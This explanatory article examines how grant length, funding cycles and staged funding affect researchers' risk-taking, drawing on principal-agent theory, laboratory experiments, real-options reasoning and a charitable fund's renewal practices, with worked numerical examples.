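# How grant length and funding cycles affect risk-taking in research

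## Grant length, funding cycles and what counts as risky research

A research grant is money that a funder gives a researcher for work whose outcome neither can specify in advance. The funder, a government agency or a charity, sets the amount and the length of the grant, and several funders have changed the length in the hope of changing the science. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity that employs biomedical scientists, lengthened its awards from five years to seven, reasoning that stable support allows researchers to take more risk, according to *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023). In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposes to explore quick, flexible grants alongside longer ones, also to encourage risk. Economists disagree about whether the length of a grant affects risk-taking.

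Suppose two biologists, Ruth and Paul, want to run the same experiment. It needs three years to give an answer, and it will probably fail. Ruth has a five-year grant. Paul has a one-year grant worth as much per year, which his funder may renew each spring. If the experiment fails in its third year, Ruth still has two years of money to start something else. Paul has to win two renewals before he has a result, and then a third after the experiment has failed. He may well prefer a smaller experiment that yields a paper by the spring. But if the idea proves hopeless in the first few months, Paul's funder can stop paying at the end of the year, while Ruth's has promised four more years of money.

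### Duration, cycle and horizon

Grant duration is the period over which the funder guarantees the money, which is five years for Ruth and one for Paul. The funding cycle is the interval between one application or renewal decision and the next. The R01 is the most common grant for independent projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency for medical research. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) count one R01 cycle from the year NIH funds a proposal until the money ends or the holder wins a competitive renewal.

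A long grant gives researchers security only if the funder honours it. US agencies cancelled thousands of grants in fiscal 2025, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026), so some researchers lost funding that was due to last for years. That security also depends on how the agency pays. An R01 normally runs for one to five twelve-month budget periods, according to the University of Utah's *NIH RO1* guide. The US administration wants NIH to commit the full sum of every research project grant at the outset in 2027, but Congress has opposed heavy use of this method and limited it, according to FABBS's *President’s FY27 Budget Request Slashes Funding for Federal Science Agencies, Again* (2026). Committing several years of money from a single year's budget leaves less for new awards that year.

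Funders also differ in what they pay for. A project grant pays for a described piece of work with a stated end. For example, NIH's *Research Project (R01)* defines the R01 as support for a "discrete, specified, circumscribed project". A person-based award goes to a researcher, who may change the work without new approval. HHMI appoints its investigators for seven years at a time, renewable indefinitely after a successful review. Tenn's *New HHMI Investigator Cohort Announced* reports that HHMI's president described the principle as investing in "people, not projects". An HHMI investigator therefore has both more time and more freedom than most R01 holders, and any comparison of the two has to separate the effects of time and freedom.

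Neither duration nor cycle captures how long a researcher can reasonably plan for. That is the effective horizon: how long a researcher can expect to stay funded, counting likely renewals. Suppose Paul's funder renews each one-year grant with probability p. He has the first year for certain, the second with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on, which makes his expected funded time in years

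1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p).

The sum is five years when p = 0.8, which is the length of Ruth's grant. It is two years when p = 0.5 and ten years when p = 0.9.

Paul's five years are still worth less than Ruth's, at least for the experiment they have in mind. His funding has a one-in-five chance of ending after each year, so he has a 64% chance (0.8²) of getting the three years the experiment needs and about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of getting all five. His average reaches five years only because he could have a much longer run, with about an 11% chance of lasting more than ten years. Ruth's advantage does wear off, however. In the last year of her grant, she has only months of money left and a decision ahead, as Paul always does.

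The formula also treats p as fixed, but Paul's chance of renewal depends on what he can show reviewers. Work is legible if an outside reviewer can easily see that it is making progress. A project that tests fifty compounds a month is legible from the start, while a three-year experiment with one result at the end is hardly legible until it finishes. NIH's review panels judge a renewal partly by the papers that credit the grant, but Azoulay and Greenblatt found that 20.8% of such papers appeared more than a year after the money ended, typically too late for the panel to see. Suppose legible work keeps Paul's chance of renewal at 0.8 and the three-year experiment lowers it to 0.7. Because he faces the decision every year, his effective horizon drops from 5 years to 3.3, and he loses a third of his expected funding.

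Ruth can also expect funding beyond her guaranteed term. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's records of 103,164 R01 cycles between 1980 and 2015, NIH renewed 45.2% of cycles, including 40.4% of first cycles and 51.5% of later ones. If every cycle lasted five years and the later rate held indefinitely, a new R01 holder could expect 1 + 0.404/(1 − 0.515), or about 1.8 cycles, which is about nine years. Paul would need a renewal probability of about 0.89 to match that. The estimate is crude, since real cycles are often shorter than five years and many scientists hold more than one grant at a time. It also leaves out the chance of regaining funding after a lapse, which is smaller than the chance of renewal. In 2015 NIH funded 16.1% of applications for new R01-type grants and 34.5% of applications for renewal.

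### Why risk and novelty differ

Risk-taking in research means choosing work whose results vary widely, with a real chance of failure. People also use "risk" for the chance of harm, as when an ethics board asks about risks to patients. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, separate that preventive sense from the speculative one that funders have in mind, in which the outcome may be good or bad. They add that a failed experiment, unlike a bad investment, usually leaves knowledge about where it was, apart from using up time and materials. The gain in knowledge ranges from nothing upwards, with most projects near the bottom and a few far above the rest.

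Novelty is how far work departs from earlier work. It often comes with risk, since an untried idea may well fail, but either can occur without the other, so one is a poor stand-in for the other.

The immunologist James Allison took a large risk by continuing his existing work. In 1995 he understood that a molecule called CTLA-4 dampens the immune response, and that blocking it might turn the immune system against tumours. Over the following decade, other attempts to treat cancer through the immune system went badly. Vaccines had little effect and several antibodies caused serious side effects, so clinicians grew sceptical and drug companies lost interest. Allison kept working on CTLA-4 with a small biotechnology firm. The resulting drug won US approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Franzoni and Stephan use his career to argue that persisting can be the risky choice. *Funding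 risky research* (Franzoni, 2023) makes the broader point that many risky lines of work are old ones, which are risky because they have failed so often.

Novel work can also be fairly safe. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite the case of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The hypothesis was bold, because it contradicted decades of medical opinion, but it was straightforward to test. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed it to show that it inflamed his stomach. The Human Genome Project is a less clear example. Nobody had sequenced three billion base pairs before, but when the project began in 1990, existing techniques were enough to guarantee eventual success. It was uncertain whether fifteen years would be enough, though a working draft took ten.

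Some of the disagreement over particular cases arises because "risk" covers several things. A project can fail because the hypothesis is wrong, because the team cannot carry out the experiment, because a rival gets there first, or because colleagues refuse to accept the result. Marshall and Warren ran little risk of being unable to carry out their experiments and a good deal of risk that colleagues would reject their results. The teams racing to make human insulin in bacteria in the late 1970s faced limited scientific doubt but hard technical problems and fierce competition.

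Grant records also suggest that novelty and risk are different. In an observational study, Azoulay and Greenblatt measured the risk and novelty of each R01 cycle from the papers it produced, then compared renewal rates after adjusting for the investigator, the institution and the grant. One of their measures of risk was the gap between a grant's most and least cited papers. By that measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of cycles 9.5 percentage points less often than the safest tenth, but more novel cycles had higher renewal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt do not claim that risk caused the lower rate, but novelty and risk would be unlikely to have opposite associations with renewal if they were the same thing. A study that finds that long grants lead to newer topics has therefore not shown that they lead to riskier work.

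A third related idea is exploration, which means trying an untested approach. Its opposite, exploitation, means continuing with one known to work. A drug company explores when it spends a cash windfall on an unfamiliar class of molecule, and exploits when it spends the money on a larger trial of its best-selling drug. Allison fits neither description well, because his approach was familiar to him but untested in patients. Franzoni (2022), in *Last Word on the Discussion*, explains that she and Stephan left these terms and measures of novelty out of their definition of risk because both have specialised meanings that readers from other disciplines would find hard to follow.

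### How long grants last

Myers and Tham used Dimensions, a database of publicly reported grants, to study awards made between 2000 and 2012 to researchers at about 150 of the US universities that spend the most on research. They kept grants from US funders that lasted ten years or less and were worth $2 million or less, which left 222,041. The limits on length and size excluded about one in seven of the grants with a known value, including the largest. The median grant was about $300,000 over three years. Grants of more than six years were very rare, and fewer than 1.5% of grants both ran past six years and came to less than $1 million, the kind of small, long grant that might serve as insurance.

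Longer grants were also larger. Each extra year came with about $500,000 more in total and about $40,000 more per year. Comparing long grants with short ones therefore also means comparing well-funded researchers with less well-funded ones, so it cannot show by itself whether length or funding made the difference. Myers and Tham suggest that grant lengths cluster so tightly because funders may be staging their investments, paying for a few years and learning from the results before they pay for more. Rules may also play a part, since NIH caps a single grant segment at five years.

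The three-year norm seems to have lasted. NSF (2023) put the average length of its research grants at 3.1 years in fiscal 2022, and its latest budget request estimates 3.0 years for fiscal 2025. Over the same period, the share of research grant proposals it funded fell from 27% to an estimated 18%. Worse odds of winning the next grant can shorten the time a researcher can plan for, even when the length of grants hardly changes.

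The table lists typical grant lengths, which range from under a year to seven years. The European Research Council (ERC) figures come from the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme* and the ERC's own terms for its Plus Grants. The sum for HHMI comes from Harvard Medical School.

| Length | Award | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | Many philanthropic grants to individuals in AI safety | Usually a salary or stipend |
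| 18 months | ERC Proof of Concept grant | €150,000 |
| About 3 years | NSF research grant | Median of $154,200 a year (fiscal 2025 estimate) |
| 1 to 5 years | NIH R01 | No fixed limit; the budget must fit the project |
| 5 years | ERC Starting Grant | Up to €1.5 million, with possible additions |
| 4 to 7 years | ERC Plus Grant | Up to €7 million |
| 7 years, renewable | HHMI investigator | About $11 million, including salary |

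There are three competing views on how such differences in length affect research. HHMI and some other funders hold that a long guarantee frees researchers to attempt work that will probably fail. Others hold that money does more good in short grants, or in instalments that depend on progress, because funders can stop supporting failing work sooner. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, emphasise that staged grants are good at promoting productive use of the funds. Myers and Tham asked professors how they would use hypothetical grants, and concluded that length by itself only slightly changes what researchers choose to do, and that the design of a grant matters more for who applies.

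## Why long grants might encourage risk

Myers and Tham trace HHMI's argument for longer awards to economic theory on how firms should pay people whose results are uncertain, including papers by Bengt Holmström and Gustavo Manso. Both papers study a principal, who puts up the money, and an agent, who does the work, when the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The usual example is shareholders and managers. Although neither paper is mainly about grants, funders and scientists have a similar relationship.

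### Pay when results are noisy

Holmström (1988), in *Agency Costs and Innovation*, which a journal published the following year, asked why large firms seem to innovate less than small ones. Part of his answer is that the results of innovative work say little about how well someone did it. In his simplest model, a project's payoff equals the agent's effort plus random noise with variance σ². The agent's dislike of risk is r, and an effort of e costs the agent ke²/2. If the principal pays a salary plus a share α of the payoff, the best share is

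α = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

With rk = 1, the agent should get half of the payoff when the variance is 1 and a fifth when it is 4. Pay should depend less on the outcome when the project is noisier, because a large share would mostly reward and punish luck.

This argument supports tolerating failure, but not the freedom that HHMI gives its investigators. Weaker rewards also reduce effort, so Holmström expects principals to supervise innovative work more closely. He adds that restricting the agent's other activities can make sense when results are hard to measure. The model also cannot explain why anyone would pick a riskier project, because the agent chooses only how hard to work, not how risky the project is.

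### A known method and an untested one

Manso's model in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the agent chooses to use a known method, try a new one or shirk, which succeeds less often than either. Everyone knows that the known method succeeds with probability a, so nobody learns anything from its results. The new method's estimated probability of success starts at b, rises to c after one success and falls after one failure. Manso assumes that b < a < c, so the new method is at first less likely to succeed than the known one, but becomes more likely to succeed if it works the first time.

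To explore, in this model, is to try the new method, keep it after a success and go back to the known method after a failure. Leaving aside pay and effort, exploring produces more successes over two periods if

b > a/(1 + c − a).

The right-hand side is smaller than a, so it can be worth starting with the option that has worse odds because of what the agent learns from trying it. With more periods, the agent has longer to use that information and should accept even worse odds at the start.

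Suppose Ruth and Paul each have a known method that succeeds with probability 0.5 in any year. They could instead try a new method, which has a 0.3 probability of being sound. It succeeds with probability 0.9 each year if it is sound and 0.2 if it is not. Its chance of success in the first year is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. After one success, the probability that the method is sound rises to about 0.66, and its chance of working again is also about 0.66. After a first-year failure, the probability that it is sound falls to about 0.05, so it makes sense to drop it. In the table, they drop the new method after any failure.

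| Funding and outcome | New method first | Known method only |
|---|---|---|
| Two guaranteed years: expected successes | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Three guaranteed years: expected successes | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| Five guaranteed years: expected successes | 2.73 | 2.50 |
| Up to three years, any failure ends funding: expected funded years | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| Up to three years, any failure ends funding: expected successes | 0.91 | 0.88 |

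Exploring yields 0.09 fewer successes in the first year, then 0.07 more in the second and 0.09 more in the third. Two years are slightly too short to recover the loss, but three are enough. Ruth, who has five guaranteed years, clearly should explore.

Suppose Paul's funder stops paying after any failed year. Such frequent reviews make him cautious only if he values staying funded for its own sake and does not look far ahead. Exploring gives him a 41% chance of surviving the first review, against 50% with the known method. If he mainly wants to keep his laboratory open for the next three years, he should play safe. If he cares only about successes, he should explore, even though one failure would end his funding. He should also explore if he wants to stay funded but looks four years ahead. Exploring then gives him 1.91 expected funded years against 1.88, because a method that has already worked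 twice will probably keep working.

### The contract that makes exploring worthwhile

Ruth and Paul lose nothing personally by choosing one method over the other. Manso's agent does, and the principal sees only the results, so has to use pay to influence the choice. A contract sets a payment for each result in the first period and for each sequence of results over both periods. The table below applies Manso's formulas to the probabilities he used for his graphs. The known method succeeds with probability 0.5. The new one succeeds with probability 0.3 at first and 0.7 after a success. If the agent shirks, the probability of success is 0.25. Using either method takes the agent one unit of effort per period.

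| Results | Total pay under the cheapest contract for the known method | Total pay under the cheapest contract for exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8 | 13.3 |
| Success, then failure | 4 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 4 | 4.7 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.7 |

The contract for the known method is ordinary pay for performance, with four units for each success. The contract for exploring pays nothing for an early success on its own, because paying for one would draw the agent to the known method, which is more likely to work at first. Most of the reward comes after two successes. The contract also pays fairly well for a failure followed by a success, which gives the agent a reason to keep working after a failure.

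Even an agent who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, because an early failure is better evidence that the agent tried something new. With these numbers, a first-period failure is 1.4 times as likely under the new method as under the known one, while two successes are slightly less likely. An early failure could also mean that the agent did nothing, so the principal keeps the payment for it small and relies on a large late reward to discourage shirking. When the new method is less likely to fail at first, the best contract does not pay for failure at all, though it still holds back the reward for an early success.

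The principal must commit to these payments at the start. If contracts last only one period, the principal can reward an early success, which favours the known method, or an early failure, which favours shirking. With the numbers above, a series of one-period contracts can induce exploration only if the new method takes less than about 28% as much effort as the known one. The known method requires no such commitment, because paying four units per success works equally well one period at a time. This result is the closest the theory comes to a direct argument for one long grant over a series of short ones.

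In Manso's analysis, job security does not always help. The threat of dismissal after a failure discourages shirking, but it also makes the known method more attractive. If the agent is mainly tempted to shirk, the principal should dismiss the agent more readily than seems efficient after the failure. If the agent is mainly tempted to play safe, the principal should keep paying even when stopping after the failure looks better. Exploring also requires prompt feedback, because an agent who does not know that the first attempt failed cannot switch methods. In a model where the principal sees the early results first, Manso finds that the principal should share them with an agent who is exploring.

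For simplicity, the model assumes that the agent is indifferent to risk and cannot receive negative pay, and that both sides agree on the odds. Manso argues that an agent who disliked risk would need a similar contract, and that adding periods would strengthen his results. Allowing more than two outcomes could change the results, since a spectacular early success might then deserve a reward. He also leaves open which kinds of people different contracts would attract.

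The contract is the cheapest way to obtain exploration, but exploration may still not be worth paying for. In the example above, exploring produces 0.86 expected successes, compared with 1.00 for the known method, and the principal pays an average of 4.7 units for it instead of 4. The theory therefore justifies tolerating failure only if a funder believes its researchers' untested ideas are better than the one in this example.

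### The lemonade stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and lemon and sugar content. In a letter, the previous manager described a recipe that worked well in the business district and mentioned never having tried other locations. The school was the most profitable location, but only with a very different recipe. Participants could therefore fine-tune a decent strategy or accept poor early profits while looking for a better one.

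Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 51 participants to receive a fixed wage, 46 to receive half of their profits throughout, and 47 to receive half of their profits from the last ten periods only. The third group therefore lost nothing by failing early. By the final period, more than 80% of this group were selling at the school, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those sharing profits throughout. The third group also had the highest average profit per period over the whole game, at 111 francs (the experiment's currency), compared with 102 and 96 for the other two.

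The fixed-wage group could also fail without losing pay, but it earned nothing extra for success. Its members spent about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other two groups, and kept fewer records of what they had tried. Tolerance for early failure worked better when it came with a reward for later success.

The two remaining pay schemes are closer to a grant review. Both again paid half of the profits from the last ten periods, but the game ended at the halfway point for anyone who had earned less than 800 francs by then. In one group of 71 people, the 18% who missed this target received nothing for their play. In the other group, which had 78 people, the 27% who missed it received 250 francs as compensation. The threat of early termination made people much more cautious in the first half. They chose a location outside the business district 47% of the time, or 59%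 if they could expect compensation, compared with 82% for participants who did not face the threat.

Among participants who reached the end, 45% of those without compensation were selling at the school, compared with 65% of those with it. That comparison leaves out everyone who missed the target. When Ederer and Manso looked at where all participants were selling after ten periods, the threat still reduced the share at the school, but the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically significant. They also point out that the harm from the threat depends on people being able to reach the target without exploring. Researchers would have less reason to avoid exploration if safe work were unlikely to pass a review.

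The main result might have arisen partly because people took their pay scheme as a hint about the best strategy. Ederer and Manso therefore showed another 70 people both performance schemes and assigned each person one by rolling a die. Under the scheme that excluded early profits, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% under ordinary profit-sharing.

They also ran a smaller experiment in which 30 people chose to search for gold on one of two mountains or stay at home. One mountain had known odds and the other was either rich or worthless. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 people tried it first under a tolerant scheme that ignored early results, compared with 9 under ordinary profit-sharing. When the chance was only 5%, the tolerant scheme encouraged idleness. Under it, 17 of the 30 stayed at home in the first period, and an employer would have earned more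 from ordinary profit-sharing.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that pay can affect exploration. It is weaker evidence about science, because the players' task took about an hour and a better strategy was certain to exist, while someone planning a three-year experiment can't be sure there is one.

### Tolerance for failure in firms

Studies of firms are closer to real research, but none assigned incentives at random. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, studied companies that had gone public with backing from venture capitalists, who invest in young firms in stages. They measured an investor's tolerance by its willingness to keep funding ventures that were doing badly. Companies with more tolerant investors were more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for ventures with a high risk of failure. Tolerant investors may pick more innovative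 companies, though Tian and Wang report that this does not explain their results. They also found that capital shortages and career concerns made investors less tolerant, especially at less experienced venture capital firms. Staff at research funders may face similar pressures.

Josh Lerner and Julie Wulf (2007) studied how companies paid their heads of research. According to Manso's summary, companies that gave these executives more long-term incentives had more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives were unrelated to innovation. This fits his model's emphasis on late rewards, but companies with better research prospects may also choose to pay their research heads this way. Ederer and Manso make the same general criticism of studies of existing pay schemes, and it was one of their reasons for running an experiment.

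### From pay contracts to grants

Unlike Manso's contracts, which pay the worker for results, a grant mostly pays for the work. Ruth's grant covers reagents and assistants, and she gets no bonus if the experiment succeeds. Her main rewards are reputation and later funding, much of which comes from people other than her present funder. A funder that lengthens her grant therefore provides only the part of Manso's contract that protects her from losing money after an early failure. Most of the reward for late success is left to universities, other scientists and future review panels. If they reward a late discovery generously, her position resembles that of the players who shared in later profits; otherwise, it is closer to that of the players on a fixed wage.

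Reputation can also encourage caution. Holmström describes managers whose investors judge them by past results but cannot see which projects they chose. Such managers tend to favour projects that pay off quickly. Investors expect this, but a manager who chose a slower project would still look worse than the rest. A young scientist looking for a permanent job has much the same problem, and a long grant does not change how long hiring committees will wait for results.

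Tenure does protect researchers from their employer, and Manso uses it as an example of the commitment his theory calls for. The survey by Myers and Tham suggests that researchers may need this protection as well as a long grant. It randomly varied the length of hypothetical grants, and longer ones made professors more willing to pursue riskier projects only if they already had tenure. The effect was small and concerns what professors said they would do, but it fits the idea that long-term funding is of limited use to someone who may soon lose their job.

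A long grant also doesn't necessarily tolerate early failure. The successful pay scheme in the lemonade experiment ignored the first ten periods. If a panel judges Ruth's renewal on all five years of her grant, a failed first year still counts against her, although she has four more years to make up for it. The funder would come closer to Manso's contract if it told the panel to disregard the early years. In principle, Paul's funder could tolerate early failure with one-year grants by promising to renew them after an honest failure. But Paul has to believe the promise, and the funder may regret it once his experiment has failed. A guaranteed term makes the promise credible, but it also ties up money in work that the funder might prefer to stop.

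The strength of the argument also depends on how much of the researcher's work the funder can observe. In Manso's model, the principal observes only results, and he notes that a principal who could observe the agent's actions more precisely should rely more on paying for those actions directly. The funder of a project grant reads a proposal before paying, so it can choose a risky project itself and hold the researcher to the plan. With a person-based award, the researcher can switch to safer work without asking, so the incentives that Manso describes matter more. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested the theory on HHMI investigators, who hold such awards.

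## Why short grants might spend money better

Paul's funder can drop a hopeless idea after a year and spend the money it saves on someone else, which Ruth's funder can't do. Supporters of short grants base their case on this saving. Some economists also argue that a funder who can stop early will fund radical work that a more patient funder would turn down.

### The option to continue

Staged funding means paying in instalments, each dependent on a review of progress. Economists compare it to buying an option, because paying for the first stage gives the funder the right, but not the obligation, to pay for the second. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out this approach to investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) had already given a simple example.

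In a simple example, the first phase of a project costs $1 and has an even chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, the project needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. A funder committed to finishing it would lose 20 cents on average, because the expected cost is $3. A funder who is free to stop would not pay $4 for something worth $2.80, so they would pay $1 for an even chance of $2.80 and gain 40 cents on average. The right to stop is therefore worth 60 cents, which is enough to make the project worth starting.

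That right becomes more valuable as the cost becomes more uncertain. If the second phase were half as likely and twice as expensive, the expected cost would still be $3, but the funder would now gain $1.10 on average.

Pindyck limits this argument to uncertainty that only doing the work can resolve. When uncertainty will resolve without the work, waiting may be better. In his second example, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Starting now gains 20 cents, while waiting gains 60 cents on average, because the investor can drop the project if the cost rises. A biologist who needs a great deal of DNA sequencing might wait for the price to fall, but waiting reveals little about whether an untested hypothesis is true. Someone has to fund a first test of it, and a short grant limits how much the funder spends on that test.

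### Why tolerance can narrow what gets funded

The funder in Pindyck's model does not have to persuade anyone to do the work. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf added an entrepreneur who dislikes being cut off. They published a later version as *Innovation Policies* (2017). They accept Manso's point that people explore more readily when early failure does not end their funding, and they ask how promising to tolerate failure affects which projects an investor will back. They assume that investors cannot adjust their tolerance for each project, because a reputation for patience applies to everything they fund.

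In the model, an investor pays for the first of two stages, and the result changes everyone's estimate of what the project is worth. The second stage is worth more than it costs if that result is good, and less if it is bad. After a bad result, an uncommitted investor stops, but a committed one carries on because stopping would damage a reputation worth more than the expected loss from continuing.

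Entrepreneurs dislike early failure, so they will accept a smaller share of the profits from an investor who commits to keep funding them. But that investor needs a larger share to make up for the money lost by carrying on after bad results, and this has to come from the profits of projects that succeed. The loss is greatest when a bad first stage shows that the project is almost worthless. Some projects cannot earn enough to cover the loss, so a committed investor turns them down.

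Let Y be the cost of the second stage, F the expected value of completing it after a bad first stage, and D the amount the entrepreneur would pay to avoid being stopped. Ignoring interest, the project creates more value with an investor who will stop if

Y − F > D.

The left-hand side is the loss from carrying on. The table shows two example research projects. In both, the first stage costs £100,000 and has an even chance of going well, the second stage costs £400,000, and D is £100,000. The last two rows subtract the funder's expected spending and, where the funder may stop, the expected cost to the researcher.

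| | Cautious project | Radical project |
|---|---|---|
| Value of completing it after a good first stage | £650,000 | £960,000 |
| Value of completing it after a bad first stage | £390,000 | £0 |
| Expected gain if the funder has promised to finish | £20,000 | −£20,000 |
| Expected gain if the funder stops after a bad first stage | −£25,000 | £130,000 |

After a bad start, finishing the cautious project loses only £10,000, so it makes sense to let the researcher continue, but finishing the radical one loses £400,000. A funder that has promised to finish whatever it starts will choose the cautious project, while one that is ready to stop a project after a bad start will choose the radical one.

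Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call the second project more experimental, which they distinguish from being riskier. A project is experimental if its first stage reveals a lot about its value. A long shot that gives no sign of success until the end is risky, but the right to stop it early is worth nothing. The three-year experiment that Ruth and Paul want to run is like this, because a review after one year would have no result to go on. The argument for short grants therefore applies to radical work that produces early evidence of whether it is working.

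Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf use doctoral programmes as one example. Chicago had a reputation for dropping many students after their general exams, while MIT graduated most of those it admitted. Their model implies that Chicago should take more unconventional applicants, since it can drop those who do not prove themselves. They offer no admissions data to test this.

Competition among investors can make the problem worse. If most entrepreneurs fear early failure, investors may all promise patience to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the most experimental projects. Entrepreneurs may also fear failure less where it is common, because being stopped then carries less stigma. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest that this helps to explain a shortage of radical start-ups in Europe and Japan, but their evidence is mostly anecdotal. They mention Skype, whose European founders got early funding from American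 venture capitalists.

A research funder usually takes no share of the results, so it cannot charge researchers for promising to fund their projects to the end. With a limited budget of £3 million, it could start six projects like those in the table if it promised to finish them all, or expect to start ten and finish five if it stopped projects after bad first stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that universities and government laboratories tolerate failure and still produce radical work, because their projects do not have to earn a return. A charity could do the same if it accepted less from each pound it spent.

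Tian and Wang found that companies with tolerant investors were more innovative, but their sample contains only companies that had gone public, so the finding doesn't account for any ventures that tolerant investors refused to back. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that tolerance encourages innovation in funded projects but discourages investors from funding some others, and they cite two working papers from 2013 that gave initial support to both claims.

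### The case from a grantmaker

The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), a charitable fund concerned with catastrophic risks, especially from AI and pandemics, set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. In an online question session that December, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, said the fund would back projects that were likely to fail, in the hope that a few would succeed greatly, but would not want to keep paying for something that was clearly not working. To win a second grant, a researcher had to have made strong progress, and the managers had to believe that working independently was still that person's best option.

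Gleave expected most grants to end without renewal anyway, because many paid for a single project or a change of career. He saw a first grant partly as a way for people to show employers what they could do through independent work, at no cost to the employer. He argued that employers otherwise avoid candidates who might turn out to be either excellent or poor, because firing people harms morale and probation takes up a lot of supervisors' time. Another manager, Asya Bergal, argued that if a short grant reveals that someone moving into AI safety from another field is good at the work, the fund has in a sense paid for a whole career of research.

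On this view, the end of a grant need not mean failure, since a researcher who leaves for a good job may have done what the fund hoped. The value of the first grant also does not depend entirely on whether the fund renews it, because an employer can act on what the grant reveals.

However, the managers had limited means of judging results. All grantees had to file progress reports, but the fund evaluated past work in detail only when someone applied for renewal. Many grants were too small to justify closer evaluation. The managers scored proposals from −5 to +5 but did not formally forecast how grants would turn out. Oliver Habryka, another manager, said they lacked the capacity to assess a growing organisation well enough to justify giving it even $500,000 a year.

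### What one review is worth

How much a funder gains by ending grants early depends on how well it can tell promising work from the rest. Suppose ten researchers cost £100,000 a year each, and four of them are doing promising work. If the funder commits to all ten for five years, it spends £5 million and gets 20 years of promising research, at a cost of £250,000 for each of those years.

Now suppose the funder reviews everyone after the first year and gives four more years to those who pass. The review is right 80% of the time, for promising and unpromising researchers alike. The first year costs £1 million. On average, 3.2 of the four promising researchers pass, along with 1.2 of the other six, and their remaining four years cost £1.76 million. In total, the funder spends £2.76 million and gets 16.8 years of work from promising researchers, or about £164,000 for each of those years.

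If the review is right with probability q, the cost in pounds of each promising researcher-year is

100,000 × (34 − 8q)/(4 + 16q).

| Accuracy of the review | Promising researcher-years (out of 20) | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.0 | £250,000 |
| 60% | 13.6 | £215,000 |
| 70% | 15.2 | £187,000 |
| 80% | 16.8 | £164,000 |
| 90% | 18.4 | £146,000 |
| 100% | 20.0 | £130,000 |

A review no better than a coin toss doesn't reduce the cost of each promising researcher-year, because it removes promising and unpromising researchers in equal proportion. Even a fairly poor review reduces it, at least before counting the time the review takes. With a review that is 80% accurate, the funder could use the original £5 million to start funding about 18 researchers instead of ten, and would get about 30 promising researcher-years instead of 20. This assumes the funder can find eight more researchers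 who are, on average, as promising as the first ten.

In this example, if the funder reviewed everyone each year, with the same accuracy and independent errors, the cost would fall only slightly further, to about £156,000. But only 41% of the promising researchers would still have funding in the fifth year, compared with 80% under a single review. A one-year trial followed by a four-year guarantee keeps most of the saving and gives researchers who pass the trial much of the security Ruth has.

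### Reviews that stop the wrong work

The example treats mistakes as random, but they may fall mostly on work that is slow to show results. A review that passes 80% of promising researchers might drop exactly those whose progress is hard to see. The cost per researcher-year would be the same, but the funder would have lost that kind of research. If the best results come disproportionately from slow work, the loss could outweigh the saving. Azoulay and Greenblatt found papers that appeared after NIH panels had typically made their decisions, which suggests that this problem affects even grants lasting several years.

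Researchers can also put effort into looking successful. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite earlier work suggesting that entrepreneurs misrepresent their progress to secure the next round of funding. In the example, if unpromising researchers learned to pass the review half the time instead of a fifth of the time, each promising year would cost about £207,000. If they passed as often as promising ones, the cost would return to £250,000. These figures leave out the research time that everyone would lose preparing for the review.

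Funders also have to look successful. One participant in the question session suggested that the Long-Term Future Fund had an incentive to choose grants that were easy to justify to donors. Habryka agreed that the fund had faced pressure towards lower-risk grants, and thought this had greatly reduced its expected value. Gleave was more sympathetic to grants that are easy to justify, because they help donors hold a fund to account. If managers also prefer easily justified work when they renew grants, being ready to stop funding a project will not make them more willing to support radical research.

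Even without deception, too many projects may end early. Pindyck cites a 1991 study by Jeffrey MacKie-Mason of projects in which investors pay the costs but managers decide whether to continue. The study showed that too many projects end early when the two sides have conflicting interests and unequal information about costs. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf identify another reason. Once the deal is done, an investor who can stop funding the project does not bear the entrepreneur's losses from early failure, and so may push for a first stage that is closer to all or nothing.

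A researcher on a short grant can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to the work, such as a fall in donations. In a separate paper on venture capital, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that fear of a future shortage of money hurts innovative ventures most, and these are also the ventures that gain the most from staged funding. A funder can protect a venture from a shortage by paying more at the start, but then gives up some of the value of being able to stop funding it.

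### People who leave or never apply

The saving from a review also depends on who accepts the terms. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf acknowledge that people with very experimental ideas may prefer to stay in salaried jobs if the only investors willing to back them are quick to stop funding. Those investors would then have few radical projects to choose from. Someone at the question session had a similar worry about independent researchers, who might return to safer work in universities or established organisations if one grant did not lead to another.

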